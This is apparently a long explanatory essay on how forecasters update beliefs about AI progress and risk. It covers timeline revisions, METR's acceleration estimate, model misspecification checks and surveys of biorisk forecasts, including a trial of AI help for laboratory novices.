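Greenblatt made an unusually well-documented update on results that did not surprise most people. At the start of 2025, he thought very fast progress was plausible, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. METR measured a horizon of a little over two hours for GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

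Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Greenblatt still moved his dates later because he had given significant weight to much faster progress, which had not happened. A fourfold rise lowers the probability of the faster trend in the example for the same reason. Greenblatt also thought the data fitted a one-time bump when o3 came out, followed by growth closer to the historical rate.

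The results also made it less likely that AI would level off soon after GPT-4. Greenblatt saw a reasonable case that this should raise the chance of automation by 2033, but he judged it weaker than the evidence for delay. This helps explain why his probability fell less for 2033 than for the earlier date.

One reader asked Greenblatt whether he was reading too much into a single release. Greenblatt replied on Redwood Research's blog that his update came mostly from the year as a whole, and that GPT-5 had only prompted him to write it up.

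By April 2026 he had raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 back to about 26%, almost exactly what it had been at the start of 2025. The drop from 25% to 15% implies a likelihood ratio of about two against early automation, and the rise from 15% to 26% implies about two in favour. These are modest updates for someone who follows the subject full time.

Among other things, he had underestimated how well AI would do on software tasks that need no new ideas and whose results it can easily check. He had expected the 50% time horizon on such tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but now put it at about 20 times. An AI system can write tests for these tasks and keep correcting its mistakes until the program passes. He also called his probabilities unstable, and had moved somewhat towards later dates in the week before he published them.

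Later that month, Greenblatt considered Anthropic's report that its technical staff put their productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about fourfold. He wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that if AI really helped as much as having everyone work four times as fast, his median wait for fully automated programming would fall from 4 years to about 1.3. Nearly all of that change would come from AI being further along than he had realised, rather than from faster progress afterwards.

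He did not make the change, because his own estimate of the speed-up was only about 1.55. Anthropic later disclosed that the figure came from an informal poll on its workplace chat, with 130 responses. In Bayes' rule, the evidence D is therefore the poll result, not the fourfold speed-up. If employees would give roughly the same quick answer whether the true speed-up was 1.5 or 4, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the poll should barely change the forecast.

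### How people update in practice

Some forecasters changed their forecasts a lot in the autumn of 2026. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier. Even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they later inferred from METR's report, a surprisal of more than 4.6 bits. By November 10, all of them expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had previously given a 50% chance of one before 2029. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's forecast moved at least as far in three months. Earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects it by 2030.

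Whether METR's report justified such large changes depends on how noisy its estimate was, which readers have little way to check. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Tadepalli offers the alternative explanation that Anthropic may have increased the computing power it uses for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, twice the usual amount would speed up progress 1.24 times with no extra help from AI. The more of the acceleration this explains, the closer the likelihood ratio is to 1. Tadepalli also points out that evidence about automating AI research does little to show whether the resulting systems would soon surpass experts in every other field.

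Mowshowitz thinks the updates went in the right direction but that some people overreacted. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that many of them seemed to be making up for earlier failures to update, since the companies had been reporting similar things for months. Anyone who expected METR to confirm those reports should already have moved most of the way. By the rules of probability, a person's current forecast has to equal the average of the forecasts they might hold after seeing some evidence, weighted by how likely each one is.

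The 264 members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel who answered the same question twice, nine months apart, changed their forecasts much less. The question asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 on the scale is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity.

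| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |

Most people hardly changed their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than that. But the levels are far apart, so the averages understate the change. Someone who moves a fifth of their probability up one level, for example from electricity to agriculture, raises their expected score by only 0.20. The most common first choice among superforecasters also changed, from technology of the decade to technology of the century.

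In the 2022 tournament, four months of argument barely moved either side. Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if the participants were carefully applying Bayes' rule, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on long-range questions because the answers would not be known soon. As support, Karger and colleagues report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not especially extreme short-range ones. Those participants also overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

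A more charitable explanation is that many people already knew the main arguments about AI risk by 2022. An argument that someone has already heard has a likelihood ratio of 1, so hearing it again should not change their forecast. People who interpret the evidence in the same way can also still disagree because they started from different forecasts. The result that moves one forecaster from 30% to 81% moves another from 5% to only 35%.

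The panel also had less reason to change its forecast because its question was about 2040. In the doubling-time example, both trends pass a threshold five doublings away within three years, so learning which trend is right hardly affects a forecast for 14 years ahead. AI's effect on society by then may depend more on regulation, cost and how readily people adopt it.

Caution doesn't fully explain small updates. The tournament's superforecasters gave low odds to the later MATH score even though Minerva had set its record in the month the tournament began. When the evidence bears so directly on a question, a small update looks more like underreaction.

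One sign of underreaction is a series of revisions in the same direction, since forecasters who use all the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Greenblatt revised down and then up. The AI Futures Project brought its dates forward in April, August and November 2026, but three moves in the same direction would happen by chance about one time in four. The panel has answered its question about 2040 only twice, so we can't yet tell whether its single rise reflects slow learning or a reasonable response to nine months of news.

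## When does a surprise show that the forecaster's model is wrong?

Bayes' rule divides a forecaster's belief among the possibilities she has listed, even if all of them are wrong. In the doubling-time example, she listed only two possibilities, that the horizon doubles every 7 months or that it doubles every 4 months. Suppose the measured horizon doubles 5 times in a year, a 32-fold rise. The 7-month trend would give 1.7 doublings and the 4-month trend would give 3.0.

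With noise of 0.5 doublings, the likelihood ratio is about 800,000 in favour of the faster trend, whose probability rises from 30% to more than 99.999%. But the result is four standard deviations above even that trend's prediction. If horizons really doubled every 4 months, growth this fast would occur in about 3 years out of 100,000. The faster trend's probability rises only because the result is even less likely under the slower trend.

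A forecaster who trusted this calculation would expect the next five doublings to take 20 months, even though the last five took 12 months. Her model is misspecified, because neither trend it allows describes what is happening.

The noise figure is also part of the model and may be what is wrong. With noise of 1.0, the faster trend gives a 2.3% chance of 5 doublings or more, so that result would be unusual but no reason to abandon the trend.

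### Leaving room for "none of these"

The forecaster could have assigned a 2% probability to neither trend being right. To apply Bayes' rule, she has to say what she would expect to see in that case. Suppose she spreads that 2% evenly between 0 and 10 doublings a year and keeps the noise at 0.5.

| | 7-month trend | 4-month trend | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 68.6% | 29.4% | 2% |
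| After 2.8 doublings | 19% | 80% | 0.7% |
| After 5 doublings | almost 0 | 4% | 96% |

An ordinary result makes "none of these" less likely, while an extreme one makes it much more likely than the other explanations. It is good for detecting that the others may be wrong but nearly useless for forecasting, because it predicts only that next year's growth will be between 0 and 10 doublings. The 96% also depends on that arbitrary range. If she had spread the probability between 0 and 100 doublings, it would have been 72%.

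Forecasters often make this allowance by adjusting a model's output. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how Lifland did so with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model in December 2025. With his inputs, the model's median date for fully automated programming was late 2030, but he moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He had also moved the previous model's date later, and by then he thought that adjustment had been right. But moving a date later helps only if the model's date is too early, and within a year Lifland thought the progress the model predicted had been too slow.

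### Checking a model against its own predictions

In 1980 the statistician George Box distinguished between estimating the quantities in a model, which Bayes' rule does well, and criticising the model itself, which he did by comparing the data with what the model had predicted. In 2013 Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi made the related argument that good Bayesian statisticians don't just update within a model but also test it, and are prepared to replace it.

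The usual method is a posterior predictive check. The forecaster fits the model to the data, simulates many data sets from the fitted model, and checks whether the real data look unusual beside them. She needs to compare them on a feature that the fitting didn't already force the model to match.

Suppose horizons grow by 1.7 doublings in the first year, 2.7 in the second and 3.7 in the third. A constant trend of 2.7 doublings a year predicts the three-year total exactly. But if the noise is 0.5 doublings and independent from year to year, growth in the third year would exceed growth in the first by 2 doublings or more in only about one in 430 simulations. No other constant doubling time would make that gap more likely, so the error is in assuming a constant trend. If the noise were 1.0 doublings, the same pattern would appear in about 8% of simulations, and the forecaster would have little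 reason to change her model.

A sign test is cruder but needs only the forecaster's medians. Each outcome has a 50% chance of landing above a calibrated forecaster's median, so the chance that 8 or more of 10 independent outcomes do so is 56/1,024, or 5.5%. Correlation weakens the test. If the outcomes follow bell curves and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the number landing above the median is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and the chance of 8 or more is 3/11, or 27%.

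In AI Digest's survey for 2025, five of the seven numerical outcomes were above the median forecast. This is weak evidence of bias, because unbiased forecasts would have five or more outcomes above the median 23% of the time even if the outcomes were independent. Counting outcomes above the median also fails to detect forecasters whose errors fall evenly on both sides but are much larger than their intervals allow.

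### Predictable revisions

A person's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. In a 2023 essay on predictable updating about AI risk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that people can easily break this rule. They may accept in the abstract that AI will become much more capable, but still become much more worried when they see it happen. If they can foresee that reaction and think it would be reasonable, they should be more worried already.

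The rule also limits how far forecasters can expect to move. A forecaster at 15% can assign at most a 25% chance (0.15/0.60) to ever reaching 60%. If the chance were any higher, their average future forecast would exceed 15% even if the forecast fell to zero in every other case.

A series of revisions in one direction can be a sign of underreaction, but it can also occur when a forecaster is updating correctly. For example, a forecaster who gives a 12% chance to a breakthrough this year should lower it slightly after each month without one. She has an 88% chance of revising down twelve times in a row, balanced by a 12% chance of a large jump upward.

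Median dates can also drift predictably, because the rule applies to probabilities and averages but not to medians. In the original doubling-time example, a threshold five doublings away has a 70% chance of taking 35 months and a 30% chance of taking 20, so the median wait is 35. Conclusive evidence would either leave the median at 35 or reduce it to 20. So the AI Futures Project's three moves towards earlier medians in 2026 are weaker evidence of underreaction than three increases in the probability of automation by a fixed date would be. They also followed a large move towards later dates in December 2025.

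The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned the rule into a test of whether people's beliefs move too much or too little. If *p* is the probability now and *p′* the probability after the next piece of evidence, then

E[(*p′* − *p*)²] = *p*(1 − *p*) − E[*p′*(1 − *p′*)]

The left side is the expected squared movement, and the right side is the expected fall in uncertainty. Uncertainty here is *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Over many questions, total movement should roughly equal the total fall in uncertainty. More movement suggests forecasters are reacting to noise, and less suggests they are reacting too slowly.

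Greenblatt's probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 went from 25% to 15% and then to 26%. His total movement, the sum of the squared changes, was 0.022 (0.10² + 0.11²), while his uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p) for a probability p, rose slightly from 0.188 to 0.192. If many of his forecasts moved like this without becoming more certain, he would be overreacting, but a single one is almost no evidence of that. A forecaster who climbs from 10% to 100% in eighteen equal steps shows the opposite pattern, because her movement of 0.045 is only half the fall in her uncertainty.

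### The AI Futures Model in November 2026

The AI Futures Project faced a real case of possible misspecification when METR reported on Anthropic's pace of progress. The project's model simulates how AI takes over AI research in three stages:

1. AI learns to do all of a leading company's programming. The December 2025 version estimated the date by extending METR's time-horizon trend, with adjustments for changes in computing power and for AI's own contribution to research.
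2. AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, until it matches the best human researcher.
3. AI research continues without people, and may speed up or run into diminishing returns.

The model runs many simulations with different inputs, some based on data and others on guesses. The December version predicted fully automated programming 3 to 5 years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, largely because its creators now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Better modelling caused more of this change than new evidence did.

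In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways of dating the first stage, based on programmers' productivity and on company revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which they took as "a somewhat encouraging sign" of robustness. But the methods differed only in how they estimated the effective compute (computing power multiplied by gains from better algorithms) that AI would need to automate programming. They shared the rest of the model, so a fault there could affect all three dates.

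#### What METR estimated

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR reached its conclusion. Over eleven weeks, METR staff held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. They compared the pace of progress since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

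| Estimate | Recent pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The 95% interval understates METR's uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models to include. Brinsa also notes that the METR team was not unanimous on the overall estimate.

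METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Removing the other 20% from a doubling leaves a speed-up of about 1.7 times (2^0.8 = 1.74), which matches what Lifland and colleagues inferred.

A speed-up of this size requires AI to make researchers work far more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the project, roughly calculates what a doubling of overall progress would require. Progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast. Allowing for uncertainty in METR's figures, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it must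 speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Further improvements also become harder to find, so Cotra guesses that researchers now need to work about ten times as fast.

This fits the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's employees reported, but METR considered the informal polls very loose evidence. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on how much faster research goes when only the researchers speed up, which nobody has measured well.

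#### Did the model fail?

Under the August model, the probability of a 1.7-fold speed-up was less than 4%. This figure overstates the surprise because it refers to the true speed-up, and METR's estimate may be too high.

Allowing for measurement error could make the estimate much less surprising. As a rough calculation, suppose the forecast speed-up had a median of 1.2 and a 4% chance of exceeding 1.7, and its logarithm followed a bell curve. If METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is a 90% interval, its measurement error is about as large as the spread of the forecast. The chance of an estimate of at least 1.7 then rises from 4% to about 14%, and the surprisal falls from 4.6 bits to 2.8.

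Even a good forecaster will sometimes see a 4% event happen, so Mowshowitz's view that large updates after METR's report reveal earlier mistakes is too strong. But Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in a system card six weeks earlier, so the report was not an isolated result. The December revision had also lowered the model's estimate of how much AI would speed up research before automating it, and METR's report suggests this change was in the wrong direction.

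Lifland and his colleagues concluded that the model had been wrong. They compared the date they got by filtering its simulated futures with the dates from simpler methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
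| Extending the growth in AI's help to researchers per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the levels of automation in Anthropic's research tasks | late 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if AI can keep speeding up its own software research | some time in 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that employees report | mid-2028 |

Several of these methods use the same few figures from METR and Anthropic, so together they provide less support than the same number of independent methods would. Most of the simple extrapolations leave out further speed-ups from automation, and including them would make the forecast dates earlier.

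Filtering has the same weakness as the two-trend example, because it can only choose among futures that the old model allows. If something outside the model caused the speed-up, the remaining futures may match the 1.7 for the wrong reason. In the median remaining future, AI's research taste already matched a typical human researcher's by September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". The two descriptions don't strictly contradict each other, since taste is only one of the skills involved, but the comparison is a reason to doubt the February date.

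Lifland and colleagues considered both wrong inputs and a wrong structure as explanations for the error, but reached no firm conclusion. They inferred that each recent point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must have multiplied AI's help to researchers by a larger factor than earlier points did. If so, a model that uses the same factor for every point will fail whatever factor its creators choose.

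#### How much can outsiders check?

Anthropic redacted key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could help other companies speed up.

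METR took no payment and kept control of its conclusions. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and safety research.

The public scores can be interpreted in several ways. Across all developers, progress was 1.4 times as fast as before. If that is the better guide, and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the AI-driven speed-up is only about 1.3, at the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range that Greenblatt had expected for the year. To explain the lower figure, METR considered whether Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

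The timing of the acceleration is also uncertain. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fitted the scores quite well. Mowshowitz thinks one could defend a jump with no lasting acceleration based on public models alone, but not once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. These readings differ more on the size of the acceleration than on whether it happened.

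Naam objects that the forecasts don't match companies' records of real work. From June to October, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% reliability in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. This casts doubt on extrapolations from well-specified tasks to the replacement of human researchers. It doesn't refute METR's estimate, which concerns well-specified tasks, because the data come from a different company and use a different measure.

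The public evidence therefore supports some acceleration better than it supports the figure of 1.7. It gives the AI Futures Project good reason to widen its forecasts, but it is too limited to show which part of the model failed.

### One bad input in Bio Anchors

Cotra's 2020 forecast, known as Bio Anchors, seems to have failed for a simpler reason. She used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much effective compute training an AI with human-level abilities would take. She then estimated how fast effective compute would grow, which gave a median date of around 2050 for reaching that amount.

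Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses a later review by John Crox to compare the inputs to Cotra's forecast with data from Epoch AI. Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, while the inputs implied 3.6-fold. A gap of twelve orders of magnitude would take 22 years to close at a constant 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold.

Cotra expected algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, but they became about 3 times as efficient each year. On a logarithmic scale, this difference accounts for roughly three-quarters of the error in her forecast. Her forecasts of spending and the price of computing were fairly close.

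Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computing power needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She thought progress on a narrow, well-defined task might overstate progress towards general AI, so she chose a slower rate, equivalent to halving about every 32 months. The actual halving time was about 8 months. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold depending on the task, and that it is slow on easy tasks where researchers have already made most of the gains. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

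When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, the date for human-level AI moved to 2030. This suggests that the model's structure was reasonable but the number was wrong. However, the test can only compare the model with current forecasts, because human-level AI has not yet arrived.

The model was also overconfident, which a better central estimate would not have fixed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research noted that it used single values for important inputs such as algorithmic progress, where it should have used ranges. As a result, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median. Allowing for halving times between 8 and 32 months would have shown how strongly the date depended on algorithmic progress and where further research would help most.

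By 2022 Cotra had shortened her median timeline to about 2040, and her January 2026 forecast of time horizons soon looked too low. The two errors had different causes, but a forecaster who keeps erring in the same direction has reason to look for a common cause.

### The danger of refitting to every surprise

A forecaster can also be too quick to replace a model. A more flexible curve that includes a simpler one as a special case will always fit past results at least as well, but its forecasts may be worse.

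Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) guarded against this by testing curves on results they had not been fitted to. Its researchers used four measures of AI capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics index and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. They fitted eight types of curve to the early part of each record, measured the curves' errors over the following six months, then added the next result and repeated the process. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

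On every measure except WeirdML, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up. The best overall fit used two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for earlier models. The reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But several upward-bending curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

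On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, while companies have recently trained them for different conditions. The acceleration may therefore be limited to certain kinds of task, but WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a change reliably.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* concludes that the data on time horizons don't show which trajectory the trend is following. To see why the shape of a trend is so hard to identify, suppose horizons double every 5 months in one case, while in another the first doubling takes 5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

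| Doublings completed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 months | 14 months |
| 10 | 50 months | 33 months |
| 20 | 100 months | 44 months |
| Unlimited | never | 50 months |

After three doublings the two cases differ by less than two months, well within METR's measurement error. Yet in the second case horizons become infinite after 50 months (5/0.1), however short they were at the start.

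The forecasting model behind *AI 2027* gave substantial weight to a curve of this second kind. In 2025 the blogger titotal examined the model's code and objected that the curve had little empirical support and would predict superhuman programming within a few years from almost any starting horizon. The model's early dates could therefore result mainly from one assumption about the curve.

The December 2025 version of the project's model keeps a curve that bends upward but lets users choose a steady or slowing trend. In defence of the curve, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite. This is a reason to expect the curve to bend eventually, but it gives little indication of when, and the date matters most for a forecast of the next few years. In August, Lifland and colleagues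 acknowledged that different views on this point could produce vastly different predictions, and gave this as a reason for developing the method based on programmers' productivity.

A result that led a forecaster to choose a new curve can't also be an independent test of that curve. Five of the six dates in the AI Futures Project's comparison fall in 2027, so the November forecasts can soon be tested against new evidence. If AI companies still depend on human researchers at the end of that year, and have not deliberately slowed down, the project will have reason to suspect that it overcorrected.

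## What does a capability surprise imply about risk?

The AI Futures Project's November forecasts give dates for AI capabilities but not the probability that AI will cause harm, which also depends on how people use it and whether safeguards work.

### From capability to harm

Forecasters can write the risk as a chain of three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(C) × P(M | C) × P(F | C, M)

Here C means that an AI system with some dangerous capability exists by a certain date, M means that people or AI systems try to do harm with it, and F means that the safeguards fail to stop them. Each probability is conditional on the events before it.

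Suppose a forecaster puts the three probabilities at 20%, 10% and 30%, which gives a risk of 0.6%. If a result then shows that the capability already exists, the first probability becomes 100% and the risk rises to 3%. The rise is fivefold because she had given the capability a one-in-five chance. The risk doubles for every bit of surprisal. A forecaster who had given the capability an 80% chance, with the other two probabilities unchanged, would have started with a risk of 2.4%, so the same result would raise her estimate by only a quarter.

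Test results are usually weaker evidence than this. Suppose a model with the dangerous capability would pass a test 90% of the time, and a model without it 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the probability that the model has the capability from 20% to 36%, and the risk from 0.6% to about 1.1%.

The result doesn't directly affect the other two probabilities, but a capability that arrives early can raise the third by leaving less time to prepare. If the safeguards fail 30% of the time when finished and 90% of the time before then, a capability that arrives before they are finished carries a 9% risk instead of 3%. A researcher who helped run a trial of AI assistance in biology wrote for METR (2026) that recent filters against dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. He advises companies to start on such safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

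Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, used a longer chain of six factors to estimate the chance that one person, or a very small group, causes an epidemic. The factors range from the number of people with the means to try, through their chances of success, to the number of deaths. He put the annual probability at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if AI greatly improved what people with some scientific training could do and nobody added safeguards. The eleven experts and superforecasters who reviewed his work had median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%.

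In both pairs, the estimate rises six- or sevenfold, but the uncertainty is larger than the rise. Righetti's 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%, and its lower end equals his central estimate without the AI improvement.

### The 2025 biorisk study

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the same kind of risk. Many of the questions were conditional, meaning they asked for a probability assuming some other event happens. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

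The median rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI in early 2026 matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of how well they troubleshoot experiments. Some of the other twelve capabilities in the study had effects of similar size, and the generalists gave similar answers.

Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched them in April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also reached a second capability in the study, giving strong answers to long written questions on biological risk.

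The experts also estimated how far safeguards would reduce the risk in a different scenario, in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% without safeguards, and at 0.4% if companies protected their models against prompts designed to get round refusals and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points).

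That makes the third link in the chain as important as the first, and a test score doesn't measure it. The safeguards in this scenario also included a rule that the most capable models stay proprietary, so nobody outside the company can download them. The 0.4% figure therefore doesn't apply if people can download an equally capable model and remove its protections.

An early arrival also means more years at the higher risk. The study's estimates are only for 2028. If they held for every year from 2026 to 2030, the chance of at least one such epidemic in those five years would be about 1.5% at the lower annual rate and 7.3% at the higher one.

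### Do the two figures fit together?

The Forecasting Research Institute describes the 0.3% as unconditional, so it should already include the possibility that AI would pass the test. If E is the epidemic and T is the test result, then

P(E) = P(E | T) × P(T) + P(E | not T) × P(not T)

The last term can't be negative, so P(T) can be at most P(E) / P(E | T), which is 0.3/1.5, or 20%. It equals 20% only if the risk without the test result is zero. If that risk were 0.2%, the probability of the test result would have to be about 8% (0.1/1.3).

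This rule applies to one person's probabilities but not to a group's medians, because the median expert on one question may be far from the median on another. Each of the three invented experts below follows the rule.

| | Risk overall | Risk if AI passes | Risk if it doesn't | Chance that AI passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 80% |
| Expert B | 0.3% | 3% | 0.16% | 5% |
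| Expert C | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 80% |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 80% |

The three experts' median risks are the same as in the study and seem to imply at most a 20% chance that AI passes, but two of the three put that chance at 80%. Checking coherence properly requires each person's answers.

The real experts' answers look consistent, since people who expected the result after 2030 would probably have given it less than a 20% chance of happening by early 2026. Given their conditional forecasts, o3's score should have raised their median estimate of the risk for 2028 from 0.3% to about 1.5%.

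A later survey, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, found no such rise. Some months after o3 had matched the virologists, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists nearly the same question. The median answer was again 0.3%, although the question now also counted outbreaks that killed fewer people but caused a trillion dollars of damage.

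The two surveys had different samples, and companies had begun to add safeguards, so the comparison is loose. The first group may also have overstated how much the test result would change their minds. When the result was still hypothetical, they may have imagined a world in which AI had advanced in many other ways too. A conditional forecast reflects everything that would probably accompany the condition, not just its effects. Once o3 had passed and the world looked much as before, the score may have seemed less important.

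Forecasters in the second survey also disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. A fivefold rise is a large change for one person, but it is small compared with the differences between forecasters.

### A trial that found less help than expected

The virology test measured what a model knows, but not whether that knowledge helps a beginner in a laboratory. That help is called uplift, the improvement in what people can do when they have AI assistance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested for uplift with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience.

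The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups. One had the internet without AI tools, and the other also had the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to predict that share.

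| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The trial's designers had also been too optimistic, planning for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it.

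Chance can't explain the size of the error. If everyone in the AI group had a 27% chance of finishing, only about one trial in a million would produce as few successes as this one did (four out of 77). The result also doesn't fit the 15-point gain the forecasts implied, since a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 points worse with AI to 6 points better.

The trial was less conclusive about the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's. The 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the 2.3 in the forecasts. Because both groups had so few successes, the trial had about a one-in-four chance of missing even a threefold increase in the odds of success.

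The results showed signs of a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of five individual tasks, and a later analysis that combined all five estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off on the success rates but the closest on this ratio. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes with some confidence that AI had no large effect, but adds that estimating the exact effect would take a larger sample.

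The trial's report suggests that novices may not know what to ask or may fail to notice wrong answers. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But people who used AI more did no better on the one task with enough successes to check, so more use alone would probably not have helped much.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models also made several important errors that 2026 models no longer make. A new trial could therefore find more uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study of computer-based tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. AI may help beginners much more with computer tasks than with lab work.

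### How the forecasters changed their risk estimates

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

A modest change makes sense because the trial tested only one route to harm. Such outbreaks could also come from laboratory accidents or trained scientists. Parry and colleagues asked what the forecasters would think if a repeat of the trial in 2026 gave different results.

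| Success rate with AI in a repeat trial | Median outbreak risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
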